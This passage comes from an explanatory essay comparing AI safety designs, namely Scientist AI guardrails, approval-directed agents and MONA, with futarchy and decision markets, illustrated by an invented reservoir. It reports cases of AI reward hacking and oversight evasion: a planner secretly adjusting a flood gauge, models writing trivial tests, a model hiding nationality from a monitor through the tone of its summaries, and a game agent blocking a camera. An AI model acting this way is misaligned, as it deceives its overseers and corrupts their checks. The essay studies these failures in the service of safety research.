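The log-odds test also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a chatbot that can decline to answer, but a dam operator who does nothing keeps holding back water, which can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that systems that act need a conservative default.

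Small risks can also add up. Five actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass, but together they could take the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The safety case therefore sets a second limit on the risk from the whole period of use. Meeting the first limit at every step does not guarantee meeting the second, so designers would have to show separately that the second is met, perhaps by dividing a fixed risk budget among the actions.

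People define harm in ordinary language, which can be read in different ways. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail consider several readings and block an action if the risk is too high under any plausible one. They prefer this to a formal proof because they doubt that anyone can write a specification without loopholes. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI system it checks, since a more capable system might find a way around it.

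### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and passes through many imperfect predictors. The safety case asks how likely it is to produce a dangerous one, meaning a predictor that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the limit for the whole period of use, even with its guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

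at every step of training.

Both terms are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands by their loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. If no band had more than one dangerous predictor per billion, and training could increase that fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

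Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky replies, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only their illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

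Without independence, the number could be very different. A predictor that had never learned that a chatbot can affect anyone's mental health would give the same probability of harm with or without each reply. The rise in log-odds would be zero every time, so all 10,000 replies would get through because of one gap in the predictor's knowledge.

The safety case partly addresses this objection by requiring training to give real weight to questions about harm. Such a broad error would then increase the loss and tend to put the predictor in a different band. But R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, so moving these predictors to another band helps only if they are rare there too. An appendix gives a more detailed bound that weights each band by the chance that training ends up in it. This bound addresses the objection better, provided training reliably reaches bands where such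 ignorance is rare.

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariant training. This training favours predictors that explain the data well, and it does not reward harm. It could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it favours for another reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a coincidence is unlikely to be large, but they have to assume a limit on it to prove the theorem. Given that limit, the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

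Nobody can calculate either term directly, and the safety case contains arguments that both are small but no measurements of them. It also includes a proposed test of the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search might miss some, so finding none would not confirm it.

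A simpler result does not depend on the limit on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, so the guarded system would be safe if a system using the posterior itself were safe. Developers with limited budgets will have to stop before the predictor fully matches the posterior.

### Exclusions, criticism and tests

The bound covers only the danger that the predictor itself acquires hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other ways in which the reservoir could flood:

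- Somebody misuses an honest predictor, for example to find out when opening the gates would do the most damage.
- The predictor makes an honest error because it lacks data or computing power. Even a perfect posterior would be wrong about the snowmelt if the records gave a misleading picture of deep snow.
- An agent built on top of the predictor causes the flood, perhaps a program that runs the gates and consults the predictor along the way.
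- Somebody chooses the training data or the starting assumptions so that honest reasoning from them leads to harm.

They also leave open whether the result would hold for several predictors that interact.

For a water authority, honest error is probably the most serious of these, because a predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. This would help with errors that the other controls do not share, but if the predictor and the controls all relied on the same snow records, they could all miss the same flood.

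Excluding agents matters most for developers, since many customers want AI systems that act. One objection is that an AI system that only answers questions would lose out to systems that can search for information, run experiments and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search and use other tools, as long as this serves to improve the current answer and never trains the predictor to steer events. But the bound covers less of the system as the scaffold does more. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in the 2025 proposal that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then carrying out its answers. LawZero lists agentic extensions among its current research directions.

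Scientist AI has so far been developed more in theory than in experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, which tested existing language models. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, or added random noise to it, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network in this way during training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. That would matter for any safety test that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment does not show whether a predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues propose would lack goals.

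The safety case suggests more direct tests. Researchers could give a predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or somebody's claim, and see whether it distinguishes the two. They could rephrase or translate a question and check that the probability stays the same, or focus on subjects where the training data contained almost only claims.

A full test would require training a predictor from scratch, because a finished language model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest getting earlier evidence by retraining an existing model on the relabelled data and comparing its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models. The 2025 plan also starts with an existing language model, adapted into a guardrail that would be available sooner but offer weaker assurances.

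## Letting predicted human approval choose the action

An approval-based planner predicts what a person would think of each action, so it can work without the definition of harm that Scientist AI's guardrail needs before it can block anything. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in *Approval directed agents* (2014) as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals.

The AI system takes the action that it predicts an evaluator would rate highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, after careful thought. The evaluator rarely has to rate anything, so one chief engineer could oversee hundreds of gates. The system can also predict how the engineer would rate each gate movement if given hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants.

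Judging an action also takes less knowledge than judging an entire future. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives the example of an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice well, the evaluator doesn't need to know where the diamond is. It is enough to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI system knows. (This is still a lot to ask if the AI system has studied every snow survey on record.)

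Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to be fairly harmless. If the engineer barely glanced at the plans, the system would run the gates carelessly but have no reason to work against the town. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal might have reason to hide the error.

### The rating in June and the rating today

"Approval" could mean the rating the engineer eventually gives, the rating they would give today, or the rating they would give today after seeing a forecast. These can lead to different decisions about the same reservoir.

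Suppose, again with invented reservoir figures, that the engineer rates plans by the chance of avoiding a serious flood. The AI system forecasts the same flood risks as the markets did, 8 per cent for a release and 15 per cent for holding. The engineer is more worried about the snowmelt already in the river, and would guess 20 per cent for a release and 10 per cent for holding. A third plan is to hold the water and secretly adjust the bridge gauge to read half a metre too low. The flood risk is still 15 per cent, but two-thirds of those floods would be shallow enough to go unrecorded.

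| Plan | Expected rating in June, based on the gauge record | Rating today, based on a description of the plan | Rating today, after seeing the AI system's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the water | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hold the water | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hold the water and adjust the gauge | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises the approval it will actually receive adjusts the gauge. The record would then show no serious flood 95 times in 100, and the engineer would never learn that the system had adjusted the gauge.

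A system that chooses actions by the engineer's present approval rejects that plan, because the engineer would be appalled by it. But the system holds the water, and so repeats the engineer's mistake about the river.

A planner that first shows the engineer its forecasts releases the water if the engineer believes them. But if the forecasts showed only the expected gauge readings, and not how each plan would produce them, adjusting the gauge would again score 0.95.

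*Abstract approval-direction* warns that a system trained on people's ratings could learn to propose actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person sees them. For example, the planner could describe a plan in whatever words the engineer finds most reassuring.

### Why today's engineer rejects the gauge plan

The same problem arises when a program scores the plans. An AI system built to maximise the program's output has an incentive to rewrite the program so that it gives higher scores. Designers can remove this incentive by scoring every plan with the program as it is now. A plan to rewrite the program then scores badly, because it achieves nothing that raises the current program's score.

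With present approval, a person takes the program's place. The planner uses the engineer's judgment as it is today, before any deception, even though adjusting the gauge would leave the engineer deceived and delighted with the results. People do something similar when they decide against a lie that nobody would ever discover, because someone they admire would think less of them for it.

This protection is easy to lose in training. In one version of Christiano's design, the AI system learns from ratings that people enter after the action. A clever enough system would work out that "approval" means whatever number the engineer later enters. The system predicts the rating for each action and picks the highest. Christiano argues that a system that does only this would not try to manipulate the ratings, but tampering with the rating is a single action with a high predicted rating, so the system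 would choose it. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes are high.

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later proposal by Christiano, the engineer rates actions before they happen. One AI system proposes each action, and 99 times out of 100 the action goes ahead. The other time, a second AI system may challenge the proposal. If it does, the engineer scores both the proposal and the challenge with help from AI assistants, and the first system has to propose again. Because the engineer gives the score before the action happens, the first system could not raise its score by adjusting the gauge.

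### Replacing the engineer with a copy

A capable planner might consider billions of partial plans, expressed in a world model that nobody can read. No engineer could rate them all, so developers would have to train a rating model to imitate the engineer's judgement. The planner would then act on the rating model's scores even where the engineer would disagree. Picking the top-rated plan also tends to favour plans that the rating model overrates.

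A copy can go wrong even if it has learned the engineer's judgement well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a discussion with Christiano that people may answer a question differently if they have not experienced the earlier ones. For example, an engineer who has approved 99 small gate movements has seen the water rise and may refuse the hundredth, but a copy that considers only the hundredth might approve it.

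Yudkowsky also worried that a model of human approval might turn into a model of a goal. Most of an engineer's ratings might fit the rule that the engineer approves of whatever keeps the bridge gauge low. A model that had learned this rule would give a high rating to breaching an embankment upstream, even if that drowned a village, and the planner would end up pursuing the wrong goal.

Christiano answers that this would be a comically bad prediction, because even a very rough understanding of people is enough to know that they don't approve of being killed. He considers it an empirical question how hard such things are to learn. Yudkowsky worries that the answer might come too late, because a copy could pass every test that resembles its training and then fail on the first plan that matters.

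Christiano's answer is convincing when a plan openly involves flooding a village, but less so when the plan is a list of a thousand gate settings that would flood it, because the copy would have to understand the river to see the danger.

### Plans that the evaluator doesn't understand

A perfect copy of the engineer would still have only the engineer's knowledge. Suppose the planner discovers that a pattern in soil temperatures predicts sudden melts and proposes a gate schedule based on it. The engineer has never heard of the pattern, so the copy has no good basis for rating the schedule. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano accepts that the weaker of the AI system and the evaluator limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, such a system would play the moves its evaluator thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

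Christiano's remedy is to give the evaluator AI assistants, which could explain the soil pattern and look for flaws in the schedule. According to *Concrete approval-directed agents*, this will work only if AI systems can explain their actions almost as well as they choose them, the assistants can make the evaluator as good a judge as they are, and no AI system can learn to subvert the process.

Christiano acknowledges that explanations may be hard to get. For example, training an AI system to fly a drone well seems much easier than training it to explain why each movement of the controls was right. He had also proposed running the AI systems' messages through a less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea after realising that the systems might learn to communicate with the filter. Christiano's two main concerns about the proposal are that requiring human understanding could significantly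 harm performance and that people may become easier to manipulate as AI systems improve.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A group at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with AI systems that use an early step to set up a trick for later. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can teach such tricks because a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the steps that led to it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

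immediate reward + the evaluator's estimate of how much the step will help later

and ignores the rewards that the system goes on to collect. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the evaluator.

For example, an AI system might choose which gauges the authority will use to judge the season and then operate the gates. Ordinary training would reward it for choosing gauges on a stretch of river that never floods. Under MONA, it would get credit for the choice only if the engineer thought those gauges would be useful.

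Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this with computer code. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and they scored the program by how many of those tests it passed. Another model had already checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests the researchers had kept hidden.

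In the second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to accept them using only the summaries. The researchers wanted it to ignore nationality, but they built the data so that Welsh applicants should always be accepted and English ones always rejected. An applicant's cash flow pointed to the right answer only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

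0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

MONA scored close to that, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, but its summaries almost never set off a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, it did much worse and the MONA model was unaffected.

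The third experiment used a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The player should push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the game. The player can cheat by blocking the camera first, then pushing in two boxes to score twice. Heath (2026) took the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the original team's published data for neural networks. The ordinarily trained network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The network trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

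In each experiment, both methods used the same rewards for each step, except that MONA also needed the evaluator's foresight in the grid game. The results therefore support the claim that the length of the planning horizon matters, at least in small tasks designed to make cheating possible. MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. For example, the coding model could still have written a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. Designers also have to keep each step small enough for the evaluator to judge, and an order to "service the gauge" might be too big.

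### What the evaluator's limits cost

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A system that depended on human foresight would probably never have learned to play it.

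In the loan experiment, the extra reward came entirely from discrimination, so MONA was meant to give it up. In Go, lower reward would have meant a real loss of performance. A developer who saw only that MONA earned less reward could not tell which of these had happened.

MONA can still do better than the evaluator could alone. Suppose the evaluator rates each step by how well an expert would do from there. The system can then choose the highest-rated step at every point, including steps the expert would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the system does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. If the evaluator's foresight were also perfect, the system would do as well as any system could.

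Developers can also recover some performance by letting the system plan a few steps ahead. In the grid game, a longer horizon helped the player finish the task, but when the horizon was long enough, the player learned to block the camera. The safe horizon was longer when cheating took more steps, but nobody running a real reservoir knows how many steps the shortest way to cheat would take.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because better monitoring would probably be enough. That advice seems outdated given the escapes from containment that Bengio described in September 2026.

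A real system would also need a learned evaluator, and there is little evidence on how well one would work. In the grid game, the original team calculated approval from a player that already behaved perfectly. Heath replaced this with two simple models, one predicting the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. The best run never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time.

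This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. The player could hardly push a box into a hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made it competent or taught it to block the camera.

### Approval mixes forecasts with values

Futarchy keeps values and forecasts apart, but an approval rating combines them. If V(o) is how much the engineer values an outcome o, the engineer's rating of an action a is roughly

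R(a) = Σ P_engineer(o | a) × V(o)

where the sum covers every possible outcome. The probabilities are the engineer's own, so an AI system that predicts the rating perfectly also reproduces the engineer's errors about the river. That is why present approval chose to hold the water. A rating of 0.80 also doesn't reveal whether the engineer thinks a flood is likely or merely dislikes something else about the plan. The gauge record can show that a flood forecast was wrong, but it can't do that for a rating.

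Ratings can also lead to bad choices if the evaluator ignores the size of the harm. In *Approval directed agents*, an AI system estimates a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse if the system drives across, and expects the evaluator to know for certain whether the bridge would collapse. If the evaluator rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the system crosses. If the evaluator instead rates needless waiting 0.995, and gives 0 only to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the system waits, because waiting has an expected rating of about 0.995 and crossing still has 0.99.

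Designers can separate the two parts by asking the engineer only for V(o) and taking the probabilities from the AI system. The planner that shows its forecasts does this informally, and the engineer can still reject a plan after seeing the forecasts. Full separation would make the design similar to Hanson's, but the engineer would then judge only outcomes and might never see that a plan involved adjusting the gauge.

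Betting markets might not catch this either. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market supply the approval in their loan experiment. Traders might notice that the tone of a summary revealed the applicant's nationality, and correctly predict that the model would score well. The evaluator would see a high price and approve the summary without realising that it helped the model to discriminate. In the original experiment, the evaluator's approval did not depend on the final decision. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from the summary, the model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, even when trained with MONA.

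## Writing down what people want

With an approval-based planner, people don't have to define success, but the planner copies the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. In futarchy, the Open Agency Architecture and Scientist AI, somebody has to write down the objective.

So far the water authority has only one aim, to keep the reading on the gauge at the town bridge below six metres until the end of May. The surest way to do this is to drain the reservoir, because an empty reservoir can absorb almost any storm, but then the town runs out of water in August.

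### Four kinds of objective

Suppose the board meets in February, before the snow melts, when it can still lower the water gradually. (The reservoir figures are again invented.)

| Plan | Chance of a serious flood | Chance of a summer water shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 15% | 2% |
| Lower it by a third | 8% | 5% |
| Empty it | 1% | 60% |

Hanson's choice, a single welfare number, ranks every plan and so always gives an answer. If the number counts only floods, emptying the reservoir wins. The board can add shortages by giving them a weight w and choosing the plan with the lowest

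P(flood) + w × P(shortage)

Emptying the reservoir then scores 0.01 + 0.60w, and lowering it by a third scores 0.08 + 0.05w. Lowering it by a third is better only if w is above about 0.13, so a board that thought a shortage was a tenth as bad as a flood would empty the reservoir. A nation would need many such weights. As an illustration, Hanson suggests a weight of 10 per cent for any person anywhere and 50 per cent for allies, possible children and likely immigrants.

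A list of forbidden outcomes needs no such weights, and people who disagree about most things can often agree on what would be intolerable. The specification in davidad's design is mainly such a list. A flood limit of 10 per cent rules out keeping the reservoir full, but it allows both other plans and gives no reason to prefer either. Adding a 10 per cent limit on shortages would rule out draining the reservoir, but someone would have to think of including it. Hanson would combine a list with a number. He would give violations of basic rights a large negative weight and also let courts reject policies that violate those rights.

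A harm threshold can cover things that nobody listed. If the board asks Scientist AI's guardrail about "serious harm to the town", a drought counts. But a broad definition makes the guardrail stricter. If floods and shortages never happen in the same year, the chance of one or the other is 17 per cent with a full reservoir, 13 per cent after lowering it and 61 per cent after emptying it. A limit of 10 per cent blocks all three plans, while a limit of 15 per cent allows only the sensible one, lowering the reservoir.

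With case-by-case ratings, the board writes nothing in advance. An engineer who reads "empty the reservoir" will probably think of August immediately, but she might not if she sees only a list of gate settings.

### What happens when a measure steers decisions

Adding shortages to the formula fixes one omission, but a system that searches for high scores will look for others. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In futarchy, traders forecast measured welfare W, which is real welfare V plus an error e, so for any policy a

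E[W | a] = E[V | a] + E[e | a]

If the measure's average error is the same under every policy, it cancels out when the authority compares them. But a policy that raises the average error by 0.05 looks exactly as good as one that raises real welfare by 0.05. This can happen without anyone lying, because a trader who notices that a policy exploits the measure makes money by bidding higher on it. A better predictor will notice more such policies.

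GDP, for example, counts only paid work. A policy that moved childcare from families to paid nurseries would raise GDP even if the children were no better off. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and produced a few enormous ones. The water authority could dredge the channel under the bridge, which would keep the gauge low while streets further upstream flooded.

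Hanson answers that companies and governments already live with the risk that people will game their measures of success. Rich countries keep corruption in their GDP figures to a tolerable level, although a great deal depends on those figures. Several agencies could measure welfare separately, with the middle estimate counting as official. He would also forbid markets to approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. This rule would prevent tampering with the measurement, but probably not policies that raise measured welfare without making people better off, because whatever is measured would still be reported correctly.

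The people who write the measure can exploit it too. Representatives who want a particular road could give it a huge value in the welfare formula, and traders would then correctly forecast that building it raises measured welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down such formulas, and thinks that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy.

Things that are hard to measure raise a different problem. If a school pays teachers only for test scores, they may neglect work that isn't measured. Teachers also dislike having their pay depend on a noisy measure, so a flat salary can be better. Hanson argues that these problems don't apply to traders, who care little about noise and don't do the work they are betting on. A welfare measure can therefore include rough estimates of anything important. For the beauty of city centres, he suggests independent commissions that rank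 cities around the world.

This is a good answer to random errors, but it doesn't help if a city can win over the commissions by planting flowers along the inspection route. Hanson accepts that a crude measure does more harm when policies can push its errors in a consistent direction.

### A formula or a later verdict

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed doing without the formula. In his "predictocracy", markets forecast whether decision-makers will approve of a policy when they look back on it, and those forecasts determine what becomes law. For the reservoir, traders would bet on whether a randomly chosen board member will look back next year and approve of lowering the water. The board member could consider things that no formula mentions, and could judge decisions too small to measurably affect national welfare.

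Predictocracy is close to an approval-based planner that maximises the rating it will eventually receive, with traders predicting the rating. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson objects that legislators looking back would still pander to voters who misunderstand what policies do. After a dry August, for example, a board member might condemn a decision that was right given what was known in February. Hanson expects futarchy to make slightly more errors about values than predictocracy, but far fewer about consequences.

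Abramowicz replied that nobody knows in advance which errors would be worse. In a last response, Hanson compared the choice to fitting a curve to data. The noisier the data, the simpler the curve should be, and people's judgements of individual cases are noisy. A formula fitted to an engineer's ratings of fifty past winters could smooth out the errors she made on days when she was tired or had just seen a flood on the news. But smoothing removes only errors that vary from case to case. If she never considered the effect on fish, the formula will leave it out too.

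### Whether values and beliefs come apart

Both the AI safety designs and futarchy assume that people can say what they value before anyone forecasts what will happen. The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubted this in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007). He didn't think values and beliefs "can be so easily separated", and expected futarchy to succeed only very partially. He also stressed that democracy lets people express themselves and holds them together, which a system for finding good policies might not do.

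Cowen gave no examples, but the reservoir case provides two. The board chose the bridge gauge because it believed that the damage to the town comes from high water at the bridge. This belief about causes may be wrong. If most of the damage comes from groundwater rising into cellars, a hydrologist who knows this can't profit from it in the main market, which pays according to the gauge. She could bet in Hanson's veto market, but only if she expected the board to correct its measure within a year.

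People also change their minds about what they want when they learn what it would require. A board might insist on a flood risk below 1 per cent, based partly on a guess about what was possible, then accept 3 per cent after finding out that the lower limit meant rationing water every summer.

Hanson replied the same day on his blog, Overcoming Bias, "I never said fact-value separation was easy." He agreed that government does more than choose policies, and that a big idea like decision markets would work out very differently from what anyone expected, but he still wanted to try it on a small scale. When Cowen later told the *Telegraph* that he wouldn't use prediction markets to run an entire government, Hanson answered in another post, *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, that one could say the same of elections, judges or a free press, which are all far simpler than the problems they are meant to solve.

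These replies defend trying futarchy more than they defend the separation. But the separation can be useful without being perfect, since people can check forecasts even while they disagree about goals. Hanson also expects the separation to change what people argue about. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism*, he imagines markets settling disputes about facts while public debate turns to which measurable outcomes people want. The board's change of mind suggests that such a debate would go better if people saw forecasts while writing the objective and could return to it afterwards.

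### Values without an exchange rate

A deeper objection is that people may not have the preferences that a welfare number is supposed to record. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the same person would want in a new situation.

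Many of the values behind preferences mix description with evaluation. To decide whether an action was helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and then judge whether the action served that goal. "Serious flood" also mixes the two. The board can define it as six metres on a gauge, but that definition leaves out the reasons people mind such a flood.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. You might prefer neither without thinking them equally good, since a slight improvement to one might not make you prefer it. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. By contrast, Overcoming Bias' *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* relies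 on standard decision theory, under which one should pick the option with the highest expected utility.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several alternatives, including utilities that take a range of values. Suppose the board can't agree how bad a shortage is compared with a flood, but everyone puts the weight w between 0.05 and 0.5. Lowering the reservoir by a third beats keeping it full at every weight in that range. Emptying it is better than lowering it by a third if w is below about 0.13, and worse if w is higher. A system that used the whole range would reject keeping the reservoir full and return the other two plans to the board. A system with a single weight would choose a plan itself, which would hide the board's disagreement.

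Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. These may include managing a reservoir, but surely not a nation's welfare. For broader AI systems, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's role. Those people would still have to agree, and someone would have to decide whom to include.

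### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

People also don't have time to judge everything. In his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Vitalik Buterin proposed two ways to get more out of a small amount of human judgement.

One design is futarchy with AI traders. People vote on a measure, and AI systems, alone or together with humans, bet on how each proposal would affect it. The traders do the hard work of predicting these effects, so people only have to choose the measure, change it if they notice gaming, and later report its value.

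Buterin calls the other "distilled human judgement". It suits problems with a huge number of similar questions, such as which posts on a social network break its rules:

1. A jury answers a small sample with great care, perhaps 100 questions out of a million. It may also answer easier comparisons, such as which of two people deserves more credit and how many times more.
2. Anyone may submit answers to the entire set, normally with the help of AI.
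3. Software compares the submissions with the jury's answers and finds the mixture that fits them best. That mixture supplies the answers to all the questions.

One simple way to find the mixture is to choose weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ (jury's answer to q − Σ w_i × submission i's answer to q)²

where the outer sum covers the questions q that the jury answered. If the jury considers a flood 3 times as bad as a shortage, and two AI systems answer 2 and 6, a mixture of 75 per cent of the first and 25 per cent of the second matches exactly. With many questions, the software looks for the best overall compromise.

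Buterin's toy example divides the credit for defeating Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. The person who runs the program acts as the jury, and the program already contains several complete lists of who deserves how much. In Buterin's run, a mix of about 80 per cent DeepSeek's list and 20 per cent Claude's matched the jury best, ahead of any single list. Those percentages would also determine how much each submitter earned. Buterin adds that people would still have to vote on whether defeating Sauron was the right goal, since they might prefer an alliance with him.

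Hanson's futarchy paper contains a similar idea, which it credits to Peter McCluskey, for applying distilled judgement to the objective itself. Representatives would choose a set of hypothetical test cases, and private groups would propose welfare formulas. A jury or the legislature would later decide a random sample of the cases. The official formula would be the one that speculators expected to make the fewest errors.

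### What happened when jurors tried it

Buterin provided money for Deep Funding, a trial that divides grants among the software projects Ethereum depends on. AI models estimated how much each project was worth, and jurors compared pairs of projects. The trial received 30 entries, and the organisers used the winning model's predictions to divide the money, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

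The blogger kronosapiens (2025), who had helped design the jury process, analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. Two jurors who saw the same pair agreed on which project was more valuable 89 per cent of the time when the projects came from a varied group, but only 63 per cent when both were core parts of Ethereum. Random choices would agree half the time. These figures rest on just 28 and 60 pairs, but they suggest that a jury is least reliable on close questions, where its judgement is most needed. The analysis found little sign that jurors who took longer judged better.

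Jurors also exaggerated. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the developer's account of a later version of the voting app, reports that the median juror rated one project in a pair 5 times as valuable as the other. The values that best fit all the answers together implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it, and Solidity ended up with about a quarter of all the funding. The app gave the juror no way to foresee this, so nobody knows whether the juror intended it.

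Verdict tried to help jurors by showing them AI-written summaries and an AI model's suggested answer. For the thousands of smaller components, it filled in AI-generated weights, and the people who maintain each project typically corrected four to seven of them. This made the task manageable, but it also gave contestants a shortcut. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, treated the pre-filled weights as the strongest evidence of what jurors would say, because most jurors probably changed only a few. A model that scores well in this way has partly predicted another AI model's output, so people's preferences influence the result less than they seem to.

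Only about 20 people completed the process, even with Buterin's publicity. The developer recommends requiring projects to supply a juror before they can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would also be judging their rivals. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez raises the more basic problem that nothing tests whether the final weights are any good.

In February 2026, Buterin went further and proposed personal AI agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he still considers "AI becomes the government" a dystopian goal. An agent that infers values from old votes would miss the kind of change of mind that the water board had when it saw the cost of its flood limit.

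### Who writes and amends the objective in each AI design

In davidad's design, stakeholders write the objective, and the AI systems that search it for gaps could well find that it allows an empty reservoir. If they miss this, the stakeholders can still vote down a plan that empties the reservoir and amend the specification before the next plan. Goodhart's law is less of a problem here than in futarchy because a plan gains nothing by exceeding the specification. The problem returns when the system chooses among the permitted plans by how well they serve the stakeholders' roughly stated wishes. If those wishes don't mention fish, the system may sacrifice any number of fish for a little more electricity.

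With Scientist AI, the designers or operators describe the harm and set the limit. Both are easy to change, which makes it easier to correct mistakes but also to weaken safeguards. After a summer of complaints about rationing, for example, a water authority could raise its flood limit in an afternoon. The design therefore needs a rule about who may make such changes, just as Hanson gives that power to elected representatives. The AI system whose actions the guardrail checks may also search for high scores, even though the guardrail itself doesn't. If that system tries to increase electricity sales, it will tend to find profitable actions whose harms fall outside every interpretation of "harm" that the guardrail considers.

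In an approval-based planner, the evaluator's judgement is the objective, so the evaluator can change the objective by reconsidering. The evaluator can reject a plan that would empty the reservoir even if no one thought to rule that out in advance. But a learned copy of the evaluator's judgement stays the same until developers retrain it, and the planner tends to favour plans that the copy overrates, which is another case of Goodhart's law. The chief engineer also sets the objective, which voters do under futarchy. Farmers who want more water in August can't outvote the engineer, so someone has to decide whose approval counts.

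Hanson's ban on letting markets change the welfare measure has no obvious equivalent in these designs. An AI system that helps people write a specification, or fills in weights for them to correct, influences the standard they will later use to judge its plans. A designer could use one system to draft the objective and a separately trained one to make the plans, and could ask people for their own answers before showing them a suggestion.

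## Forecasting what an action would cause

A board with a perfect objective can still choose badly if it relies on conditional forecasts, which futarchy's markets produce, when it needs causal ones. A conditional forecast of flooding given a water release takes into account whatever can be inferred about the weather from the release. A causal forecast gives the probability of a flood if somebody imposed the release from outside, so it excludes that inference. The two kinds of forecast can rank the same options in opposite orders.

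### How releasing water can look dangerous

Suppose a storm arrives in one week out of five. (These figures are also invented, and replace the earlier ones.) In a storm week, the flood risk is 30 per cent if the operators release water and 60 per cent if they hold it. In a calm week, it is 2 per cent either way. The operators have a good private weather service, so they release water before 90 per cent of storms and in only 10 per cent of calm weeks.

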